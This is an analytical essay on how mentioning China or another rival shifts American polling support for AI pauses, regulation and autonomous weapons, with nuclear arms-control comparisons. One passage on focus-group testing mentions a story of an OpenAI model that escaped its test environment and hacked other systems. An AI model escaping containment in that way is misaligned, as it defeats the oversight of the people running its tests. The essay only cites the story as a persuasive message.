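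Other polls from September 2026 make it less likely that the even split in Politico's poll came from a lack of concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days after the Politico poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public therefore does not seem to object to slowing down. The prospect of falling behind better explains the even split, though the pollsters worded their questions differently and people can mean different things by "slow."

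### A possible loss of the lead

In its question, Fox presented staying ahead of China as a reason to move fast. Fox did not tell voters that a careful approach would make the United States lose its lead, so voters who thought the country could be careful and still win faced no trade-off. Change Research and Politico presented falling behind as a possible result of restraint, so people who chose restraint had to accept that risk.

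Even then, the loss of the lead was presented only as a possibility. Suppose someone values the safety gained from stricter rules at 10 and counts losing the lead to China as a loss of 30. That person should support the rules if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. Respondents who read that the rules would "potentially" cede the lead can supply their own estimate of that chance, and an optimist may put it at one in ten. They could not do so if the question stipulated that the lead would be lost.

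Only 30 percent accepted the Soviet advantage in 1982. None of the AI polls in the table has a condition that demanding, so their higher numbers don't show that the public worries less about China than it did about the Soviet Union. The title of Swartz's article also overstates the Change Research condition. It says voters choose safety "even if it means falling behind China," but the survey described falling behind only as a possibility.

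The size of the loss is just as vague. "Falling behind" could mean that Chinese models are a month ahead for half a year, or that China gains lasting military superiority. Respondents who imagine the first would see little to lose by supporting restraint.

If about half of Politico's respondents found a slowdown acceptable, then at least 13 percent of the sample saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity and still did not accept a slowdown. Some of them may have expected the same catastrophe if a Chinese company built the system instead, in which case an American slowdown would give up the lead and remove little of the danger. Others may have thought the possibility was real but very small. The result is therefore poor evidence that people rank national advantage above survival.

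The effect of naming China is harder to measure. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules both in March 2025, when it asked about companies becoming less competitive globally, and in April 2026, when it asked about ceding the lead to China. Most Republicans favored stricter rules in 2025, but in 2026 the poll showed only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. Naming China may explain the difference, but the later question also described a bigger loss, and Republicans had heard another year of argument from their own leaders.

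The March 2025 survey also found majority support for maintaining America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, and choose safety when they have to pick. That fits the Change Research results well, but not the Politico result five months later, where restraint meant a slowdown rather than stricter rules.

### Pollsters who asked with and without the rival

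America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how mentioning China changes answers, because its pollsters questioned the same people before and after bringing it up. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The pollsters then asked whether China's Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, and whether the party could be trusted to comply with an international agreement. When they offered the original choice again, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for rapid development rose from 19 to 33 percent.

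The 16-point drop was a net decline of about a quarter in the original support. Most of the change went to rapid development, since the share who chose neither rose by only two points. The drop was far smaller than the 42-point drop for the Freeze, as one would expect when pollsters raise a threat and let people judge it rather than telling them to assume a loss.

The questions in between were one-sided. Respondents thought about Chinese leadership and dishonesty but were not told, for example, that China could steal and use unsafe American systems. Sixteen points is therefore probably closer to the upper end than to the middle of the range of effects a short survey can produce by mentioning the threat.

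Forty-three percent agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk than moving fast, but only 33 percent then chose rapid development. So at least a tenth of the public saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk and still did not want rapid development. Some of them may have believed that the United States could keep its lead under limits. According to the project's advice on using the data, the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions," but rapid development remains a minority position.

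Fox News polls provide a second comparison, in which mentioning China appears to have made no difference. Eight in ten voters chose care over staying ahead of countries like China in December 2025, and 80 percent chose protecting the public over promoting innovation in May 2026. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points.

The May and December totals match, but the support came from somewhat different age groups. In May, 88 percent of voters 65 and over wanted to protect the public interest, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than voters over 65 to want a careful approach.

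Mentioning China may have moved older voters toward speed, which would fit other surveys. Older people are much more likely than the young to say that American leadership in AI matters, and in the America's New Majority Project survey only 23 percent of Gen Z respondents thought Chinese leadership was the greater risk. But the May question was also about regulation, and 69 percent of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those over 65. Young voters may favor going slowly but have less faith in government rules. In that case the order of the age groups could have reversed even if neither question had mentioned China. Both explanations could be partly right, and a poll of 1,000 includes few people under 30.

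The polls were also taken five months apart, which makes them harder to compare. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults in June 2026, reports that optimism about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and the economy had declined over the previous year. If concern about AI was growing, Fox would probably have found a little more support for caution in May whatever the wording. That change in mood could have hidden some of the effect of mentioning China, or there may have been no such effect.

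The AI Policy Institute asked several of its questions on the same two days in June 2026, so at least timing does not complicate the comparison. When the question included no arguments and no rival, 65 percent preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review. After reading that regulation could create red tape, 68 percent preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs. When the argument for speed was that American companies should "stay ahead of foreign competitors," 69 percent chose safety review. Mentioning competitors therefore did not noticeably reduce support.

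The question was a weak test of the rival argument, though, partly because neither option said who would end up ahead. It also presented national security mostly as a reason for restraint. The safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure, while the option for speed said only that the government would help companies develop AI quickly.

Support was 55 percent in the institute's question about shared international standards, which included the objection about China. That was 14 points lower than in the question on foreign competitors, but the mention of China may not explain the whole difference. International coordination may just be less popular than domestic rules, whether or not anyone mentions China. In Fox's May poll, voters split 51 to 49 between coordinating with other countries and acting independently.

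### The Sanders–Casar bill as a baseline

These comparisons lack a measure of support for a real slowdown before anyone mentions the downside, which a poll on the September 2026 bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar seems to provide. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the poll on September 10, six days before Politico published its own. If Politico's respondents divided about evenly, the difference between the two polls is roughly 18 points, close to the 16-point drop that America's New Majority Project found.

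The 68 percent is a baseline only if the question left China out, and a headline about support for a bill does not show that it did. The bill also combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, and a voter may have liked one part and tolerated the other. Politico asked about a slowdown of no stated length and told respondents what it was supposed to prevent. Even if only one of the two questions mentioned China, the 18-point gap would also reflect these other differences.

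Support also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's temporary ban was chosen by 63 percent over no regulation, but by only 21 percent when mandatory standards were available. The bill's 68 percent support is close to the first figure, and many of its supporters may likewise have imagined that the alternative was to do nothing about AI.

### Sponsors and their wording

TechNet asked voters twice whether they preferred one national AI policy or 50 state policies. In between, they answered twelve other questions, four of which mentioned China, adversaries or foreign nations. One asked how concerned they were that a "fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China." Only one of the twelve included an argument for the states, a single sentence saying that federal regulation was too slow and states should lead.

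Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent. The second question opened with a statement that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, then asked for a preference "after learning more." That wording encourages people to reconsider, so four points is a small effect for so much argument. TechNet led its press release with the 75 percent and did not mention the 71.

The release also changed the meaning of another result. In TechNet's poll, 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to find security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The release omitted the word "national" and reported agreement that state and local authorities should not set security standards. Many people who think the federal government should handle national security would presumably still let a state require companies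 to protect residents' data.

None of this measures opposition to restraint, because a single national policy could be strict or lenient. TechNet also left out the option of letting states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Half of likely voters chose that option in June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute offered three arrangements. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 16 percent would not let states regulate AI, which the institute calls the weakest proposal it tested. But the people who would bar states now and those who would have them give way to Congress later add up to 66 percent, close to TechNet's 71 percent, so the two sponsors may have found nearly the same opinions and described them in opposite ways.

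Supporters of regulation also design questions to their advantage. In a poll released in May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked about 750 Republican voters how the government should approach "risky AI systems" (ARI, 2026). Half chose a safety review like the one for new medications, 41 percent chose a requirement for government approval before release, and 9 percent chose neither. In total, 91 percent chose strong regulation, but the question had no milder option. A month later, the AI Policy Institute gave Republicans the option of voluntary review, and 62 percent chose required review. Both groups favor regulation, so the gap probably has more to do with the voluntary option than with the sponsors' politics.

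The AI Policy Institute says that most of its forced-choice questions pair each option with its strongest objection. It lists among skeptics' objections that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China." But the question in which respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8 percent does not mention China. It also describes no regulation in terms that opponents of regulation would be unlikely to choose, as a policy under which users bear all responsibility for illegal activity and companies face no further requirements.

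Each side also links its preferred policy to the rivalry with China. TechNet presented a national standard as a way to keep the country competitive. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people cared more about giving developers freedom to innovate or about "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Seventy-one percent chose the second and 17 percent the first. Anyone who wanted to beat China would naturally have chosen the second option, which sounded like regulation. In another question, 70 percent supported requiring companies to protect their models against foreign governments, even though the question included critics' warnings about costs and slower development.

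In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), ARI told 2,076 registered voters in February that China's latest models had drawn level with American ones, a premise that opponents of regulation usually supply. Two of the three answers expressed alarm. Forty-seven percent of voters said this threatened national security, 30 percent said China could overtake the American economy, and 23 percent were not concerned. In the 2026 survey of Republicans, ARI suggested that President Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" across a negotiating table. That wording presents an agreement with China as a victory over it, which is an appealing way to describe restraint to Trump's voters.

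These examples show that worry about China can support either side of the AI debate. Questions that link the worry to theft or misuse of American systems will tend to raise support for rules, while questions that link it to the speed of American companies will tend to lower it. Pollsters who want a neutral result would have to include both arguments, since both are plausible.

The Human Artistry Campaign's March 2026 survey compared support for AI restraint with support for leading China, instead of asking respondents to choose between them. The campaign is a coalition of creative organizations representing actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology.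 Pairing copyright with guardrails suited the campaign, since readers could take the popularity of safety measures as support for artists' legal claims.

Whoever wrote the questions, the headline goes further than the data, because separate ratings do not show which goal people would give up.

The ranking does not seem to depend on the sponsor. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey by a news agency and a university-affiliated research center, eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). At least a quarter of the public must have rated both goals that highly, and their answers to a forced choice would depend heavily on how a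 pollster described the trade-off.

Sponsorship does not explain the lopsided results either. Fox News, which has no obvious stake in AI regulation, found a larger majority for caution than the AI Policy Institute did. It hired a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls jointly. America's New Majority Project highlighted the danger from China and still found more support for limits than for speed, 50 percent to 33 percent.

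## Experiments that randomly assign messages about a rival

When America's New Majority Project raised the threat from China, support for limits on AI fell by 16 points. But its pollsters asked the same people before and after, so some may have changed their answer only because they thought a repeated question called for a different one. Random assignment avoids this problem by comparing groups that read about the rival with groups that don't, and these groups are alike on average, even in traits nobody measured.

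Random assignment can also help explain a correlation. Jungherr and colleagues found that, in several European countries, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive of military AI. Distrust may have caused the support, or both may have come from something else, such as following the war in Ukraine closely. A researcher could learn more by giving a random half of the sample a news report about Russian weapons and comparing the two halves' support for military AI.

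Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on AI risk messages. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. In the second round, the researchers replaced warnings from AI executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the script became more persuasive. They had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the story may not account for all of the improvement.

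Most of the experiments below vary what people read before a question and keep the question the same, rather than adding a clause about a rival to the question. Someone who supports a freeze but rejects one that favors the Soviets may not have changed their mind, because the two questions describe different policies. But if reading about a Soviet lead changes how people answer the original question, it has changed their opinion of the original policy, at least for the length of the survey.

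### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) ran an experiment on China and military AI in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The experiment was part of the same survey in which Americans rated either American or Chinese AI research. YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults, and the researchers preregistered their analysis plan.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for purposes such as autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Chance then decided what came next:

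- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to keep the country ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, according to which China had "assembled the basic components required for winning" the race.
- The risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and that an accident could escalate into nuclear conflict. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three."
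- The common humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but could also do good if people managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." One called for more investment in military AI to keep the country from falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other called for working hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages."

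| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Everyone else chose the middle answer or said they did not know. Between 12 and 16 percent of each group said they did not know for each statement, so the messages did not lead many more people to give that answer.

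The nationalist message had little effect. Agreement with investing more was 1.6 points lower than in the control group, although the message was an argument for investing more. Agreement with cooperating was 2.6 points lower. The margin of error on each difference is about 6 points before weighting, so the message could have cut support for cooperation by almost 9 points or raised it by 3 or 4. With about 500 people per group, an effect would have to be around 9 points or more for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The results make a drop of 16 points very unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

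The answers give little sign that the average hides opposite reactions, with some people rallying to the nationalist message and others recoiling from it. If many people had reacted in each way, both ends of the response scale should have grown. But the share who strongly agreed with investing more fell from 23 percent to 21, while disagreement rose by 3 points.

### The reported 27 percent

Zhang and Dafoe report that the risk message reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 percent, but the share who agreed fell by only 3.3 percentage points, from 49.4 to 46.1 percent.

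Zhang and Dafoe very probably calculated the number by giving people who did not know the average score of the whole sample. They scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree." Leaving out people who did not know, the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the risk group, a fall of 31 percent. Giving them the sample average instead changes the two averages to about 0.61 and 0.45, a fall of 27 percent. This second method also produces results very close to the published averages for American and Chinese AI research.

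A percentage change in such a score depends on where the scale starts. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been about 3.6 and 3.4, a fall of about 5 percent. The effect is about 0.16 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call small. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.

Much of the change was in how strongly people felt. Disagreement rose by 6 points, with a margin of error between 4 and 5 points before weighting, and the share who strongly agreed fell by 5. The message therefore probably had an effect. But Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If the messages had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5 percent level would be about one in four. The published answers imply a p-value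 of about 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01.

A more serious problem is that the common humanity message did not change support for investment, even though it differed from the risk message only in its quotations and contained the same paragraph about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation. Musk's mention of a third world war may have frightened people in a way the paragraph alone did not, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have canceled the paragraph's effect. Support may also have been unusually low by chance among people who read the risk message. The experiment therefore does not show that telling Americans about the dangers of an arms race reliably reduces their support for joining one.

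### A control group that already knew about the race

All four groups read about the rival. Even the control group read about an arms race with China, and both statements mentioned China again. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more message on people who had already read about the rivalry. It can't show how many people would have supported military AI, or cooperation, if nobody had mentioned a race.

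The nationalist message may have failed because people who have just read that China is spending billions on military AI learn little from hearing that China might win. If the sentence about spending had already persuaded those open to the argument, the message would appear ineffective even though the argument worked.

Some respondents may also have read the core of the risk message before the experiment. In another part of the questionnaire, Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five of thirteen challenges that AI poses for governments and companies. One of the thirteen was the US–China arms race, and its description included the message's paragraph about uncontrollable weapons almost word for word. This part comes before the experiment in the printed questionnaire. If the survey ran in that order, 766 of the 2,000 respondents had already read the paragraph, including about 38 percent of the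 control group, and the experiment would have understated the message's effect. Because the challenges were assigned at random, a researcher with the original data could check whether the risk message worked better on people who had not already read the paragraph.

Support for investing more in military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people treated the two as exact opposites. GovAI interpreted the results to mean that many people did not see the two policies as mutually exclusive, but that people who read the risk message were more likely to. The correlation in that group was −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group, but a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance in groups of this size.

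GovAI reports that 29 percent of people who favored cooperation also favored investing more. If the two answers were nearly unrelated, that figure should have been close to 48 percent, the share of the whole sample that favored investing more. The 29 percent may instead be the share of all respondents who agreed with both statements, which would fit the correlation much better.

GovAI suggests that future messages explain that investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely, which implies that the public had overlooked this trade-off. It may have, but people can also have a good reason to support both investment and cooperation, since a country may bargain better from a position of strength, as President Reagan argued about missiles in Europe. The question format may also have hidden some of the tension between the two goals. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which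 would raise the correlation between support for investment and support for cooperation.

The cooperation statement also tests restraint with a rival clause. About three times as many people in the control group agreed with it as disagreed, even though it conceded the loss of some American advantages. Support was much higher than for a freeze that favored the Soviets, which only 30 percent supported. However, giving up "some" advantages is a smaller loss than letting the rival take the lead, and the statement described cooperation that China would also take part in.

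The levels of support are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2018 few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation and no government was considering a pause. The experiment is still useful for its design and for showing how little a short message may change people's answers when they are already thinking about the rival.

### Autonomous weapons when other countries are building them

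Researchers have found clearer effects on support for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The debate began in 2013, when the political scientist Charli Carpenter ran a survey to test Human Rights Watch's claim that the public found such weapons repugnant. Carpenter (2016) recalls in *How not to measure the public conscience* that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed them, and that people who were unsure leaned toward caution.

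Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and varied the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarizes what is evidently the same experiment, an online survey of Americans in 2015. Support was 41 percent when the survey described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 percent when it described them as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

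The 20-point difference comes from changing both the purpose of the weapons and their effectiveness, not from introducing a rival. The review summarizes the effect of other countries' programs without giving a number. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, covers a talk in which Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. That is probably too strong, because even when the weapons protected soldiers and outperformed the alternatives, about four in ten people did not support them.

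Carpenter objected that Horowitz's design encouraged people to think about costs and benefits and left out the moral concerns behind much of the opposition to autonomous weapons. Respondents who hear that the weapons save soldiers, or that an enemy has them, have new reasons to support them. The experiment gave no one a comparable reason to oppose them, such as the argument that a machine cannot take responsibility for a killing. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, called Carpenter's survey the starting point for the article.

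The two disagree mainly about what counts as the public's real opinion. Random assignment shows that news of foreign programs raised support compared with a question that did not mention them, but it can't show which answer is the better guide to what people would accept. Horowitz is right that governments never decide on weapons without considering other countries. But real debates include moral arguments as well as foreign threats, so an experiment that adds only the threats will tend to overstate how far opposition would fall.

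Gallup found a similar pattern in 2025, apparently without random assignment. In its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 39 percent supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when the question supposed that other nations had developed them first. Axios headlined its story *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), but Gallup's description of the question refers only to other nations, so naming China might have produced a larger or smaller rise than 14 points.

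*AI on the Battlefield?* returns to Horowitz's question now that Americans know more about AI and the world seems less stable. It reports an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased people's support for these weapons. But competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

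The paper takes the first result as evidence that concern about security can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo. The effect of allies makes this less certain because an ally's program poses little threat, so people may have been reacting partly to something else. If friendly countries are building a weapon, it may seem more normal, or its spread may seem inevitable. Some people may also want to keep up with allies as well as rivals. News about China would then raise support for reasons that have little to do with China. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the size of the effect for rivals and for allies.

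The identity of an enemy on the battlefield seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The type of opponent had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, while information about the risk affected people in the four countries in similar ways. Because every respondent imagined one of these two opponents, the experiment does not show whether having an enemy at all affects support.

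People's reasons for opposing a weapon may determine whether news about a rival can change their minds. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of attitudes toward autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction, and on whether people object to what the weapons are or to what they would do. Someone who worries that the weapons will make mistakes may decide that falling behind China is worse, but someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to change that view because China has such a machine. Similarly, people who think it is wrong to build superintelligence at all may be less likely to change their minds than people who want more time for testing, although none of these experiments tested that.

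### AI rules and the missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly varied whether a question about an AI pause, a safety law or required testing mentioned China. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military investment and cooperation, and the other studies are about weapons. These experiments can show that news about foreign programs affects some opinions on military technology, but not how much support for regulating AI companies would fall if voters heard that China would benefit.

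Two recent experiments on AI policy are closely related, but neither varies what participants are told about a rival. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Randomly chosen groups read a fictional politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

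An optimistic statement that promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to stay at the cutting edge of technology lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised it by 6.7 points. A statement combining both arguments raised it by 4 points.

Each statement was three paragraphs long, far longer than a rival clause, yet the largest effect was under 7 points. People tend to react more to a possible loss than to an equal gain, so a politician's claim that China will win might be more powerful than a general promise of growth, though the pessimistic statement also described losses. I would be surprised if a single sentence about China, presented as an argument that people were free to reject, moved support for AI rules by much more than 10 points. A clause telling people to assume China would take the lead could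 have a far larger effect, as the 1982 freeze poll suggests.

Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people would act on their opinions. About 43 percent said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent of the sample did so on the petition website. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, even though the balanced one had increased demand for government intervention.

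*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare sets of rules with randomly assigned features. Because each feature appears with many different others, researchers can estimate how much it adds to a proposal's appeal. The study covered seven countries, and general support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Researchers could use the same design to study the effect of mentioning a rival by making China's position in AI one of the features, so that people weigh it against the rest of the proposal.

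A simpler test would ask everyone the same question about a one-year pause, but randomly assign some people to first read that China might use the time to take the lead. The researcher would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point drop in support. A third group could read the same argument with a reply, for example that China could steal and misuse an unsafe American system, to test whether the argument still lowers support when someone answers it.

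### Effects on weapons and on restraint

The results suggest that news about a rival raises support for building weapons more than it lowers support for agreements to limit them. The evidence is thin and does not cover restraint the United States would adopt alone.

| Study | What people read or supposed | Support for building | Support for restraint | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | China may win the AI arms race | Military AI investment: −1.6 points (not significant) | Cooperation with China: −2.6 points (not significant) | Yes |
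| Horowitz | Other countries or violent groups are developing autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons: increase | Not part of the comparison | Yes |
| *AI on the Battlefield?* | Rivals or allies are already developing autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons: increase | Global cooperation on limits: no effect | Yes |
| Gallup | Other nations develop autonomous weapons first | Autonomous weapons: +14 points | Not part of the comparison | Apparently not |
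| America's New Majority Project | China may become the world leader in AI | Rapid AI development: +14 points | Limits on AI development: −16 points | No |

*AI on the Battlefield?* is the best evidence for a difference because it measured both kinds of opinion in the same survey. But finding an effect on only one question does not show that the two effects differ. For example, if news about a rival raised support for the weapons by 6 points and lowered support for cooperation by 3, each with a margin of error of 5 points, only the first result would be statistically significant, yet the two effects could be the same size.

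To test directly whether naming a rival affects support for weapons and support for restraint differently, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would read about the rival and two would not, and within each pair, one group would answer a question about weapons and the other a question about restraint. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects would require about 3,100 people per group, or about 12,500 in total, which is only slightly more than Battiston and colleagues used.

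There is good reason to expect a different effect when the restraint is mutual, because a rival's weapons program is an argument both for having the same weapons and for an agreement that would stop the rival. In the earlier model, news of the program raises both *L*, the loss from holding back alone, and *G*, the gain if both sides hold back. These changes push support for an agreement in opposite directions, so it might hardly change. The near-zero correlation in the 2018 experiment fits this, since many people seem to have seen no conflict between arming and cooperating.

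A unilateral pause is different because it does nothing to stop the rival. Building and holding back are then alternatives, so a message that raises support for one will usually lower support for the other. This happened in the America's New Majority Project survey, which was not randomized. Support for rapid development rose about as much as support for limits fell, with no sign that support for restraint was more stable than support for development.

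## Restraint that binds the rival as well

If a pollster asks about an AI pause in both the United States and China, opponents can still object that China would refuse or cheat, but not that the policy leaves China out. Pollsters have asked about mutual restraint far more often for nuclear weapons than for AI.

### Nuclear cuts made alone and together

*Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) asked a probability sample of 2,264 registered voters about unilateral and mutual restraint in the same survey. The voters read a short briefing and judged the strongest arguments on each side before choosing a policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the material for balance. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) surveyed 1,000 American adults in the fall of 2023.

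| Poll | Policy | The rival's part in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, 2019 | Reduce the number of American strategic warheads | None. The alternative was to keep the same total as Russia | About one-third in favor |
| Same | Extend New START, which limits long-range nuclear weapons | Equal limits, with 18 on-site inspections a year on each side | 82% in favor |
| Same | Stay in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Each country accused the other of violations, and both denied it | 66% stay, 30% begin to withdraw |
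| Gallup, reported in March 1982 | Halve nuclear arsenals | The Soviet Union would halve its arsenal too | More than 75% in favor |
| Smetana and colleagues, 2023 | Negotiate a nuclear arms treaty with China | China would be the other party | 88% in favor |

In the 2019 survey, support for extending New START was almost 50 points higher than support for a unilateral cut. Six in ten voters would have phased out land-based long-range missiles, but most wanted to move warheads to submarines and bombers so that the American total still matched Russia's.

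Binding the rival may not explain the whole gap. New START was already in force, so some people may have supported extending it because they preferred no change, whereas a unilateral cut would have given up an existing balance.

Nuclear testing is an intermediate case. The United States stopped testing in the early 1990s and signed a treaty banning all tests, but the Senate voted against ratifying it. Overwhelming majorities of both parties wanted to continue the halt. Most voters would have kept it even if a new invention allowed the country to build a weapon that could destroy more of an adversary's arsenal, although a bare majority of Republicans would not. Voters had learned from the briefing that only North Korea had tested in the past two decades and that a global system monitors for explosions. People may therefore accept restraint without a binding treaty when they can see that rivals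 are already holding back.

The question on intermediate-range missiles comes closest to the cheating condition missing from the Freeze polls. Sixty-five percent found the case for withdrawal convincing, and that case relied heavily on Russian violations. At least 31 percent must have found it convincing and still chosen to stay. But voters read about an accusation that Russia denied, and the option of staying included renewed efforts to settle both sides' complaints. Voters who knew Russia was cheating might have answered differently.

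On March 10, 1982, three weeks before President Reagan claimed that the Soviets were ahead, the Congressional Research Service cited Gallup's finding that three-quarters of the public supported halving both the American and Soviet arsenals. Halving would have kept whichever side was ahead in the lead. By Senator Hatfield's count, it would have cut 9,000 American warheads to 4,500 and 7,000 Soviet ones to 3,500, reducing the American lead but keeping the ratio the same. Supporters apparently accepted an unchanged ratio or assumed that equal percentages were fair. The service's summary does not give Gallup's wording, so it is unclear whether they also had verification in mind.

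Talks with China drew 88 percent support, the highest figure in the table, and were probably the least demanding proposal. Negotiating commits the United States to nothing, and respondents did not have to judge any terms. They also knew little about the subject. Only 15 percent could say what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) found limited knowledge in the United States and the four European countries it covers.

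Cheating was the most common reason people gave against a treaty, at 39 percent for China and 29 percent for Russia. Smetana and colleagues attribute these concerns to "arms control opponents" in one passage and to their respondents generally in another. If only opponents answered, perhaps one American in twenty objected mainly because they feared China would cheat. If everyone answered, many supporters of a treaty also considered cheating the best argument against it.

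### What verification adds

Inspections should matter most to people who want an agreement but don't trust the rival. The earlier threshold model can include them. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation before it does any harm. Only undetected cheating then causes the loss *L*, so a person supports the agreement if

*qG* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, someone who gives the rival an even chance of complying would reject an agreement without inspections but accept one with inspections if *d* were above two-thirds. Someone who gives the rival only a one-in-five chance would need *d* above about 92 percent. Inspections can therefore replace some trust, but the most suspicious people need them to be nearly perfect.

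Describing a nuclear freeze as "verifiable" made little difference to support in the early 1980s. But people who believed the United States could verify Soviet compliance were 20 points more likely to favor a freeze than people who did not. Both results make sense if the word alone did not persuade doubters that inspections would work. *Politics of verification*, a Cold War article, explains that doubters had little other evidence to judge by because almost all the relevant information was secret. Supporters of arms control liked to say that American satellites could read Soviet license plates, while opponents made long lists of violations. The article considers both positions exaggerated.

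The 2019 briefing was more concrete because it mentioned 18 inspections a year. But every voter read about the inspections, so the 82 percent support for New START does not show how many would have supported the treaty without them.

Strict verification also constrains the country that demands it. According to *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), governments that fear cheating have a reason to want a more legally binding agreement, but such an agreement limits their own country too. The political scientist Sarah Kreps compiled the study's data from arms-control agreements proposed since 1945, so the data are evidence about governments rather than public opinion.

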